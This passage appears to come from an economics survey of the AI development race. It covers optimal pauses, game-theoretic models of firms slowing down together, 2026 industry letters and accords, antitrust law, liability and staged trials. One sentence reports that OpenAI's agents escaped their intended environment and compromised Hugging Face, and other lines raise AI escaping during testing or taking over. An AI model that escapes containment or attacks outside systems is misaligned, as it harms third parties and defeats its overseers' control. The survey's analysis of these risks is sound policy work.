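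His argument assumes that the worst-off would share in the benefits, but he does not model who would receive them. If only a tenth of the population got the 1,400-year lifespan and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77 percent. But nine people in ten would bear that risk without living any longer. For them, an earlier launch makes sense only if somebody can guarantee them a share.

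### Falling death rates

Ordinary medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. If it delivered the same 1,400 years and superintelligence offered nothing more, no risk of extinction would be worth taking. If life after launch would still be twice as good, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 14.1 years, assuming a 3 percent discount rate and the same safety progress. An expected medical breakthrough would similarly lengthen the best wait, because people could expect to survive a longer delay.

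Bostrom considers a sudden fall in death rates unlikely because new treatments take years to test and distribute. He finds that when most safety progress comes early, lower death rates lengthen the pause only modestly, unless the discount rate is low. Advanced AI might instead raise death rates before any launch, for example by helping people make biological weapons, which would shorten the pause.

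### Whether anyone can hold the pause

The advice to hurry to capability works only if developers can pause once they reach it. A developer with a lead could use that time to test its system, but Bostrom notes that leads are currently only a few months. In the example above, a three-month pause would lower the risk from 40 percent to about 23 percent, compared with 10 percent after the full 1.3 years.

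If no pause were possible, it would be better in the same model to go more slowly beforehand, so hurrying would be the wrong policy if the pause then failed. At the earlier research rate of 10 percent a year, it would be worth delaying the system by 4.6 years to cut the risk from 40 to 24.7 percent.

Governments could impose a longer pause, alone or by agreement, but Bostrom lists several ways this could go wrong. Development might move to secret or military projects. A temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. An early pause that seems pointless could also make people less willing to stop later. These dangers are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they do not show that an unprepared world could improvise one at the last moment.

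### When another month is worthwhile

In all these models, a planner should wait another month if the hazard this removes outweighs the benefits it postpones and any new danger it adds. In Jones's first model, the planner stops using AI when δ × v exceeds g, because avoiding the chance of extinction is then worth more than the lost growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, waiting also adds a month of state hazard from existing technology.

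In Bostrom's version, suppose the current risk is 20 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent, and life after launch is twice as good as now. Each person then loses the equivalent of 0.16 years of present life from a month's delay. If safety work reduces the risk by 50 percent a year, the month removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, which is worth 0.75 years, so waiting is better. If the risk falls by only 10 percent a year, the reduction is worth 0.11 years, less than the loss from delay, and the planner should launch. The decision depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. This calculation applies to a planner who counts everyone's lives, not to a company in a race.

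## Whether competing firms can slow down together

The planner in Bostrom's model can pause for as long as is worthwhile, but a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. In 2026, many people inside the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow down together. Economists published several models that year of whether competitors would slow down voluntarily and, if not, what a common rule would have to change.

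### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let society "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for a slowdown that might one day become necessary. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

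Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces their reasons. The companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control the results, and competition discourages each company and country from holding back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for a game like the one between developers A and B.

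OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capability work so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

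On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. As Gan points out, the Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

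### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (its maximum), and may change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, both face a hazard λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, but the calculation is simplest if it is constant.

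A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB), with α greater than β.

Its profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's, and equal progress by both makes both richer.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and they face no hazard. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future is worth

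1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow at the full rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. The future is then worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. The discount rate cancels out.

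For example, let α be 0.5, β 0.3, g 0.5 and r 0.3 a year. Pacing is then worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 years of current profit, and the firms prefer it to racing if the hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent a year. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 25 percent a year, racing regardless of what the other firm does is no longer an equilibrium.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
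|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 30% | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing |

Below 10 percent, either firm would break an agreement to slow down. A firm that races from the threshold is always at the front, so it faces the same hazard whatever its rival does, and its profit rises if the rival holds back. By racing, it can therefore guarantee itself at least the value it would get if both raced.

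A hazard below 10 percent may still be intolerable for everyone else, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. At 9 percent a year, two racing firms have a 59 percent chance of causing a disaster within ten years, yet each earns more than it would by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily.

Between 10 and 25 percent, each firm can pace as long as the other does and race forever if the other races. This threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that always races. But if each firm expects the other to race, both will, even though both would earn more by pacing. A firm that is level with its rival can't avoid the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival's models still expose it.

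Above 25 percent, a firm with a lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model would slow down even if its rival were certain to race. Slowing from full speed to g lowers its yearly profit growth by (1 − g)α, but it also reduces the danger, because the firm avoids the hazard until the rival reaches the threshold. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, no disaster is large enough to stop the race, because no player can reduce the danger by holding back.

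### Starting late, and cooperating dangerously

Pacing is harder to begin if the firms are already well above the threshold, because they have to stop completely and face the hazard while they wait for safety to catch up. In the example with a 15 percent hazard, two level firms will wait if safety would catch up in less than about a year. If it would take longer, they race forever. With a 30 percent hazard, they will wait for up to 2.3 years.

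Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 10 and 25 percent to 5 and 12.5 percent, because each firm gives up less growth by pacing. Patience also makes pacing easier when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, since the worst danger of a race then comes later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner suggesting that people become more impatient as existential risk rises. That impatience could make pacing harder and so raise the risk further.

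Two firms that coordinate to maximise profit might choose an arrangement that leaves the public exposed to danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if r + λ is less than α and the hazard is between the two cutoffs, both firms can earn more by taking turns advancing above the threshold than by pacing. The example with a 15 percent hazard meets this condition, because r + λ is 0.45 and α is 0.5.

The model also assumes that safety progress happens automatically and uses no resources. In practice, safety research takes compute and staff, and a firm under pressure could cut it. The threshold would then rise more slowly just when the firms were relying on it to rise.

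### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag of L years between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when the firm deploys it, so a firm that breaks an agreement to slow down can race for L years before the rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built.

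With a 15 percent hazard and the other numbers as before, their formula gives a cheating firm

10 − 6 × e^(−L/10)

years of current profit. If the rival responds at once, cheating is worth 4, less than the 5 from pacing. The two are equal at a lag of about 1.8 years, so pacing fails if progress stays hidden for longer than that. At a hazard of 11 percent, the longest lag that still permits pacing is only four months. At 20 percent it is 4.6 years, and at 25 percent or more the firms can pace whatever the lag.

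Openness about unreleased models therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Evaluators can also reassure each firm that its rival is still holding back, which helps when firms race mainly because they fear being left behind.

In this version of the model, a capability creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. That assumption is doubtful for advanced AI, because a system could escape during testing. A secret race could then cause a disaster before the rival could respond.

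### The hazard reduction a company demands

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and retaliate. In Gan's model, each company chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps to it throughout. Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard for a company to accept the delay.

Let V be the reduction in total hazard if the whole industry takes one more month. Each of N equally fast companies creates one Nth of the danger, so a company that slows down alone removes only V/N. Waiting also costs it r in discounting and lowers its chance of winning the prize. A month's head start multiplies a company's odds against each rival by e^κ, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. The expected loss from falling a month behind is κ(N − 1)π/N. The company therefore accepts the month when

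V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or equivalently V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's main case has three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ of 0.075 and π of one half. Each company requires a reduction of

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%,

or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all the companies arrive together, so waiting does not change anyone's chance of winning. The industry also counts the whole reduction in hazard and needs only 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third as much.

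These inputs produced the earlier result of 69 months and a 6 percent probability of disaster under a common rule. To achieve it, companies would have to cut capability research from 50 percent of their compute to 0.06 percent, nearly halting it. If the rule could extend the critical period by no more than a year, the best share for capability research would be 7.7 percent, and the period would last 30 months, with a 47 percent probability of disaster. Most of the improvement in the main case therefore depends on keeping the rule in place for several years.

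### When one company slows down alone

If one company adopts the 0.06 percent share by itself, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of disaster then falls only to 57 percent, and this reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve, as noted earlier. Milder restraint has a similar result. If one company cuts its share to 10 percent by itself, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

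If one company slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. When N companies are moving at nearly the same speed, the rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each company would have without winning it. For three companies, the prize must be worth more than three times that value. Gan's main case is exactly at this boundary, where a slight slowdown by one company has no effect on the others.

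A UChicago Harris article (2026) about a model by three political economists offers a more hopeful view. It explains that if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's calibration, competitors also slow down after a large commitment, but far less than the company that made it.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to limit speed would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it. This follows partly from his assumption that firms choose their research shares only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if one firm breaks the pledge, the other races in response, and that threat can be enough to make both keep it. The disagreement is largely about whether firms can see one another's speed and respond before a cheater has gained much. Fudenberg and Koh's result covers only two firms. With more,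 each firm would have to watch several rivals, and a single reckless one could end the restraint.

The Accord gives companies no such assurance about speed. Its outside auditors check safety controls, and Gan notes that signatories do not have to publish the results.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies put more into safety. Gan tests a case in which every company raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute. Racing companies then put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for customers, which is the same risk compensation as in Stafford and colleagues' model of states. The probability of disaster falls from 75 to 54 percent, a slightly larger drop than one company achieves by almost halting its own research. If a common rule also limited speed, the probability would be 4 percent. The Accord does not require any particular amount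 of safety research, so nobody can tell from its text how much audits would reduce the danger.

### How far the inputs drive the result

The 75 percent and the 18 months are both judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of disaster at full speed, a group of forecasters' estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. A racing company then requires the hazard to fall by 1.7 percent a month, 6.9 times what the industry would require under a common rule. The rule still removes most of the danger, lowering the probability of disaster from 25 percent to 3.8 percent.

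The explanation for the race is different at the lower figure, 25 percent. At 75 percent, companies would cut their research to 0.33 percent of compute if speed did not affect who won the prize, and to 3.1 percent if they still competed for it but took into account all the danger from their own research. At 25 percent, the corresponding figures are 5.2 and 3.1 percent, so making companies responsible for the harm they cause, for instance through liability, would slow them more than removing the competition for the prize.

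Gan's calibration requires racing companies to devote half their compute to capability research, but no value of κ achieves this for some inputs, such as a probability of disaster below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, a month's delay at racing speed reduces the hazard by only 0.63 percent. Even without a prize for being first, companies would need a reduction of 0.75 percent to limit research to half their compute, because they discount the future and neglect the danger to others. They would therefore devote more than half to research. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not conditional on a race at full speed.

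The calibration also fails if the critical period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month spent at a given capability level is riskier, and moving through that level faster avoids more danger. If κ keeps its original value and the period lasts nine months, the companies put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows. The calibration also fails when state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total, or when a year's pause would leave the probability of disaster above about 49 percent.

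### The number of competitors

In Gan's formula, each company requires a larger reduction in hazard when it has more rivals. The required reduction is 5.0 percent a month with two companies, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. As the number of companies rises from two to three and then four, the research share rises from 11 percent to 50 percent and then to its 95 percent limit, and the probability of disaster rises from 53 percent to 75 percent and then 81 percent.

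Gan assumes here that adding companies does not by itself add danger, because each company's share of the industry's danger shrinks as others join. If each company instead creates a fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as rivals enter, but the total danger still rises in every case he calculates, up to five companies.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

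They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This can happen because a disaster also harms firms that stay out. Suppose four firms are racing for a prize worth 20, with a 30 percent chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 100. A fifth firm expects to lose 30 if it stays out. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 32 percent, and its expected payoff is 20/5 − 32 = −28. It therefore does better by joining, even though the winner's expected payoff is 20 − 32 = −12.

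The same critical number of firms determines whether giving every firm more resources is safe. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because the firms spend part of the increase on precautions, but when there are many, they increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers can improve welfare in some conditions, and so can a cautious public competitor. UChicago Harris explains that a government project designed for safety could also encourage private firms to take more care.

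Having fewer competitors does not make the race safer in every model. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) studies a race in which extra players make everyone less reckless and only the most reckless player determines how much activity an equilibrium can sustain. In that model, the danger comes from having any competitor at all. A merger that reduced five firms to three would not help, and it might do harm. In the Armstrong model, the effect of a merger depended on which teams joined. Regulators therefore cannot judge from the number of firms alone whether a merger would make the race safer.

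### Publishing every discovery

Competitors could also remove the advantage of being first by sharing everything they learn. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. The companies then all work from the same knowledge and reach advanced AI at the same time, so extra research cannot give one of them a lead.

Publication also makes each company weigh the full danger of its own research. When one of N companies increases its effort, the common frontier moves 1/N as far as it would if all N made the same increase. This divides both the company's gain from arriving sooner and the added hazard by N, so the company faces the same trade-off as the industry. In Gan's main case, average research falls to 0.06 percent of compute, the same as under a common rule.

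This condition is hard to meet. A company that can use a discovery for a few months before publishing it has a head start for that long, and it can also keep some of its research private. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who could use published findings without offering anything in return. His model includes only the danger that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, not the danger that criminals might misuse published methods. Willison describes Anthropic's concern that people could use open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

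By "open source", companies usually mean publishing finished models from time to time. This gives no such incentive to slow down, and it can help laggards catch up while the leader keeps its newest methods secret. Gan's result is closer to an argument for a single shared research project than for companies' current open releases.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law normally prevents competitors from agreeing to develop products more slowly. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint profit, which is also the aim of a cartel. Unlike a cartel's restraint, however, this one reduces a danger to both the public and the companies.

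*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation can deter companies from testing systems jointly, sharing safety information or pooling resources, even when this would clearly be beneficial. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers a coordinated pause the most acute form of the problem. It quotes a leading company as saying that it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. The same kind of conditional promise sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but an antitrust lawyer might advise the company not to discuss it with its rivals.

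Gan separates limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Under US Department of Justice guidance, qualifying research ventures and work on standards fall under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Companies can use this to defend safety standards, but a court might still reject a limit on research. Such a limit delays better products, a harm that Gan leaves out of his model. He also cites a law firm's warning that the Accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

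*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, sets out four ways for developers to stop when a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or authorise a shared auditor to trigger a pause. A government could also require them by law to test their models and pause if necessary. A legal duty has the clearest advantage here, because companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with their rivals. Voluntary pauses also avoid a formal agreement, but leave each company unsure whether the others will pause.

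### Protection of incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A large developer may be able to afford a safety procedure that is too expensive for a new one. Both main models also preserve existing positions to some extent. In Gan's model, companies that start out equal remain equal under a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the laggard may catch up with a leader that is pacing, but the laggard has no reason to overtake it.

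Companies may support a rule because they fear disaster or because they want to spend less on competing, so their support does not show that the rule would benefit the public. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says companies' calls for regulation need not be "acts of public-minded restraint", because limits that apply to every company relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Such a rule could make everyone safer even if companies supported it out of self-interest.

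Lawmakers have tried to spare small companies. Lawfare cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have provisions that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that these exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. Few startups do frontier research, so a limit on its speed would burden them less than a general duty to file reports. But the limit would stop a well-funded newcomer from overtaking the leaders, and an exemption large enough to allow this would restart the race.

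### Rivals in other countries

A rule that applies to every company in one country puts them in a similar position to Gan's single restrained company, because foreign developers may slow down only a little or not at all. His figure of 27 percent does not apply here, since it describes one of three equal companies and one country might have most of the leading companies.

The time a domestic rule could gain depends on how far behind foreign developers are. Suppose the leading country's companies are half a year of full-speed work ahead, are just at the safety threshold, and slow to half speed. Foreign developers at full speed then need one year to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that year is free of danger because the foreign developers are still below the threshold. After that, the leading companies can stay safe only if their foreign rivals slow down too.

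## Taxes, fines, subsidies and liability

Taxes, fines, subsidies and liability leave the choice of speed to the developer, unlike a speed limit. They work only if somebody measures the danger in advance or makes the developer pay afterwards, and both are hard when the possible harm is very large.

### One shortcut and four tools

Suppose a developer can save 8 by skipping a safety test. Skipping it raises the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, and an accident would cost the developer 100 and other people 1,000. The developer's own calculation is

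8 − 0.02 × 100 = 6,

so it skips the test. Counting everyone's losses gives 8 − 0.02 × 1,100 = −14. The difference of 20 is the expected harm to others, and each of the four tools can add it to the developer's side.

| Tool | What makes the shortcut cost 20 more | What somebody has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Pigouvian tax | A charge of 20 | The added risk and the possible harm |
| Fine | A fine of 80, if inspectors catch one shortcut in four | The same, and whether the developer ran the test |
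| Safety subsidy | A payment of 20 for running the test, which a developer that skips it gives up | The same as for a fine |
| Liability | Damages of 1,000, with an added chance of 2 percent | Who caused the accident and how much harm it did |

In a race, a developer that takes the shortcut may also win the prize a rival would have won. The payment then has to exceed the expected harm, as with the charge of 25 that stopped developers A and B from racing.

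### When a safety rule helps the racers

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, examines when competitors would be better off if a rule made them all develop safely. In its model, two players race over many rounds. Safe development costs a little and moves a player one step per round, while unsafe development is free and moves it s steps. The players share a small income in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A player that always develops unsafely loses everything with probability p. Players tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than calculate the best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han later used the same payoffs per round in their experiment.

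Suppose s is 1.5, the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe player needs to finish, and the other income is too small to matter. The average payoffs per round are then as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe player | 150 × (1 − p) | 75 × (1 − p) |

Two unsafe players finish in two thirds of the time, so they earn 75 per round instead of 50 before accounting for the probability of disaster, p. Both are better off developing safely if 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p), so p must be above 33 percent. Under imitation, however, the strategy that spreads is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safe players average 25 against that mix and unsafe players average 112.5 × (1 − p), so safe development spreads only if p is above 78 percent. If unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development,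 the two thresholds for p are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

| Chance of disaster | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | Imitation favours | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | Unsafe | Each loses 10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | Unsafe | Each gains 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | Safe | None |

Han and colleagues call these three cases the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. Regulation helps only in the dilemma zone. With more than two players, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a single unsafe player can beat any number of safe ones.

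If the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more and the advice can reverse. For example, suppose the players share an income of 4 per round, safety costs each player 1, and unsafe development carries a 20 percent risk of disaster. Without inspections, unsafe development spreads and each player earns 1.6 per round. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds and a player who is caught earns nothing that round, safe development spreads instead, but each player earns only 1.

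These results include only the players' earnings. In the main version of the model, a disaster hurts only the player that took the risk. An extension spreads the loss among the racers but not to the public. In the 20 percent case above, unsafe development earns each player an extra 10. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than 50 on the same scale, the expected harm to them would exceed that gain, and the rule would be worthwhile. For a disaster that could harm millions of people, the innovation zone would be much smaller than the model's formula implies.

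### Why sanctions can overregulate

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which safe players can give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. They might slow a rival by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and speed one up by sharing knowledge and staff. These actions only loosely resemble government fines and subsidies, because competitors carry them out.

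If a safe player gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce an unsafe rival's speed by 1, the safe player then moves at 0.7 and its rival at 0.5, so the safe player wins the prize. Because the sanction decides the race whatever the level of risk, it deters too much unsafe development. Unsafe development becomes less common even when the risk of disaster is 20 percent and both players would have earned more by being unsafe.

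A cruder sanction, in which punishing a rival brings both players to a complete stop, avoids this problem. Neither player then earns anything from the race. Safe players that punish average 25 against an even mix, and unsafe players average 37.5 × (1 − p). Safety has the advantage exactly when p is above 33 percent, which is also when safety is better for both players.

Rewards don't change behavior in the low-risk zone because players stop giving them. Safe players that accept rewards without returning them move faster than those that give them, and unsafe players then beat both. In the dilemma zone, rewards usually reduce unsafe development less than sanctions do, unless a reward sets the giver back a lot but helps the recipient even more. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, while strong sanctions suit technologies with a known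 high risk, such as new aircraft and medical products.

That conclusion does not apply to a government subsidy, which would not die out. In the 20 percent case, paying every safe player more than 65 per round would make safe development spread, but the players' earnings from the race itself would fall from 60 to 50. A subsidy that large would overregulate, as a fine can.

Small fines, by contrast, can be too weak. When the prize is large and close, taking away an unsafe player's income for one round barely changes the results, because the player is racing for the prize.

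### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator that does not know the level of risk could let developers choose whether to promise safety and punish only those that break the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds this option to the model. A player that is willing to promise develops safely if its rival promises too, and unsafely otherwise.

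An unsafe player that refuses to promise can therefore no longer exploit a safe one. It always meets an unsafe rival and earns 75 × (1 − p), while two players that keep their promises earn 50 each. Leaving aside the small cost of making a promise, promises spread when p is above 33 percent and players continue without them when it is below, so the regulator doesn't need to know which case applies.

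The penalty for cheating still has to be large enough to remove the gain from it. At a 60 percent risk, a player that promises safety and then breaks the promise earns 60 against an honest rival, 10 more than if it had kept the promise. A pledge without penalties, like the White House Accord, does not remove that gain. The players also promise only what benefits themselves, so people outside the race have no say in whether they make a promise.

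### When customers pay for accidents

Companies that build products on another company's model often bear the cost of the model's mistakes. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice, the agency may lose business or pay a penalty. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which several competing firms build on one provider's model. The provider bears none of the accident costs, but it still has a reason to make its model safer because the firms will then pay more for access.

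The provider chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. The provider's safety training helps every firm, but a firm's own data is more relevant to its product.

Suppose ten firms each want a safety level of 8. Each unit of a firm's own training data adds 1 to that firm's level, while n units of the provider's data add √n to every firm's level. All data costs the same. One more unit from the provider saves each firm 0.5/√n units of its own, or 5/√n across all ten, so it is worth adding provider data until n reaches 25, when the total saving falls to one unit. If the provider captures only half of this saving through its fees, it stops at about 6 units, and the firms make up the difference with their own data. Their products are just as safe, but the total cost rises from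 55 units of data to about 61.

Competition between the firms can increase safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In Tsoy's formulas, five firms with moderately similar products might invest about 1.5 times that amount. But fiercer competition can also reduce investment by shrinking the firms' profits. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm to users, so a firm that invests more than would maximise that measure is not necessarily being too careful.

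In the model, the effect of an audit also depends on where it takes place. In the example, requiring the provider to use 25 units of data would make safety cheaper but no product safer, because each firm would cut its own training. The provider would need to use more than 64 units to raise every product above a safety level of 8. A minimum standard for the finished products would have an effect as soon as it exceeded 8.

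In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. The subsidies should go to the firms if the firms do some safety training themselves, and otherwise to the provider. Very strict rules could make firms give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement in all these comparisons.

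Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would change only the fee, because the provider would pass on the cost. Liability beyond what the firms already bear would increase safety investment if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it would mainly make AI less profitable and could reduce investment.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers have much less reason to pay to prevent. The travel agency would pay for a chatbot that gives correct legal advice, but it would gain almost nothing from a safeguard that stops someone else from using the same model to design a virus.

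### Rules before harm, liability after it

Holding developers liable after a technology causes harm, instead of banning it beforehand, lets society use it if it turns out to be safe. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares liability with bans for two competing designs of a technology, either of which might be harmful. As in his work on adoption, people discover the harm only through use. He finds that liability often does better than banning a design or research on it, because liability makes developers account for possible harm without giving up the possible benefits.

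For instance, suppose a design is worth 10 to its users and has a 30 percent chance of causing a loss of 15 to others. Expected damages are 4.5, so a company that would have to pay them still adopts the design. Society's expected gain is then 5.5, compared with zero under a ban.

Research can also make a harmful technology worth keeping. If the design is worth 10 and turns out to cause harm of 15, society should abandon it. If further research has raised its value to 20, society can keep it and still gain 5. Gans therefore finds a reason to put more research into the leading design, instead of always spreading it across alternatives in case the leader turns out to be harmful. Both arguments depend on the harm being small enough for society to bear and for the company to pay.

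Liability also works less well if developers are too optimistic. Suppose a release is worth 50, and society believes there is a 10 percent chance that it will cause harm of 1,000. If the developer thinks the chance is only 2 percent, it expects to pay 20 in damages and releases the system, although society expects to lose 50. Multiplying the damages by five would correct this, but a court would have to know what the developer believed to choose the right multiple. A tax of 100 before release would stop the developer whatever it believed. But the developer also decides how much to test, and that decision depends on what it expects the tests to show.

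Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that taxes on either expected or actual harm generally fail for this reason. They propose that the regulator either allow a release immediately or first require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society without the regulator needing to know the developer's beliefs.

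In the example, suppose a trial with 1 percent of users always reveals the harm. If the system is dangerous, the trial causes a loss of 10 instead of 1,000. The expected value of the policy is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44,

compared with −50 for an immediate release and 0 for a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of such a trial.

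The advantage disappears if a small trial can cause the full harm. The model assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, an assumption that fits misinformation better than a system that escapes human control. If the 1 percent trial could still cause a loss of 1,000, its expected value would be 45 − 100 = −55, worse than releasing the system immediately.

An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that mandatory testing or regulatory approval was not enough alone, and recommended combining it with liability. If tests are cheap, adding liability to mandatory testing comes close to the best outcome, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

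### A company that cannot pay

A company worth 100 that causes harm of 10,000 can pay for at most 1 percent of that harm, whatever the court orders. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a safety measure costs 5 a year and lowers the yearly chance of this harm from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. It prevents an expected yearly loss of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so it is worth its cost. But it saves the company only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 a year, so the company doesn't adopt it.

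Punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation, do not help if they apply only after the catastrophe, because the company loses its 100 whether the court orders it to pay 10,000 or 50,000. They could help only if the same danger causes smaller accidents first and courts award punitive damages for those. If the measure also lowers the chance of a minor accident by 10 percentage points, and that accident would cost the company 10, the measure saves the company 1.1 in total, which is still too little for the company to adopt it. Adding punitive damages of 50 to each minor accident raises the saving to 6.1, and the company adopts the measure.

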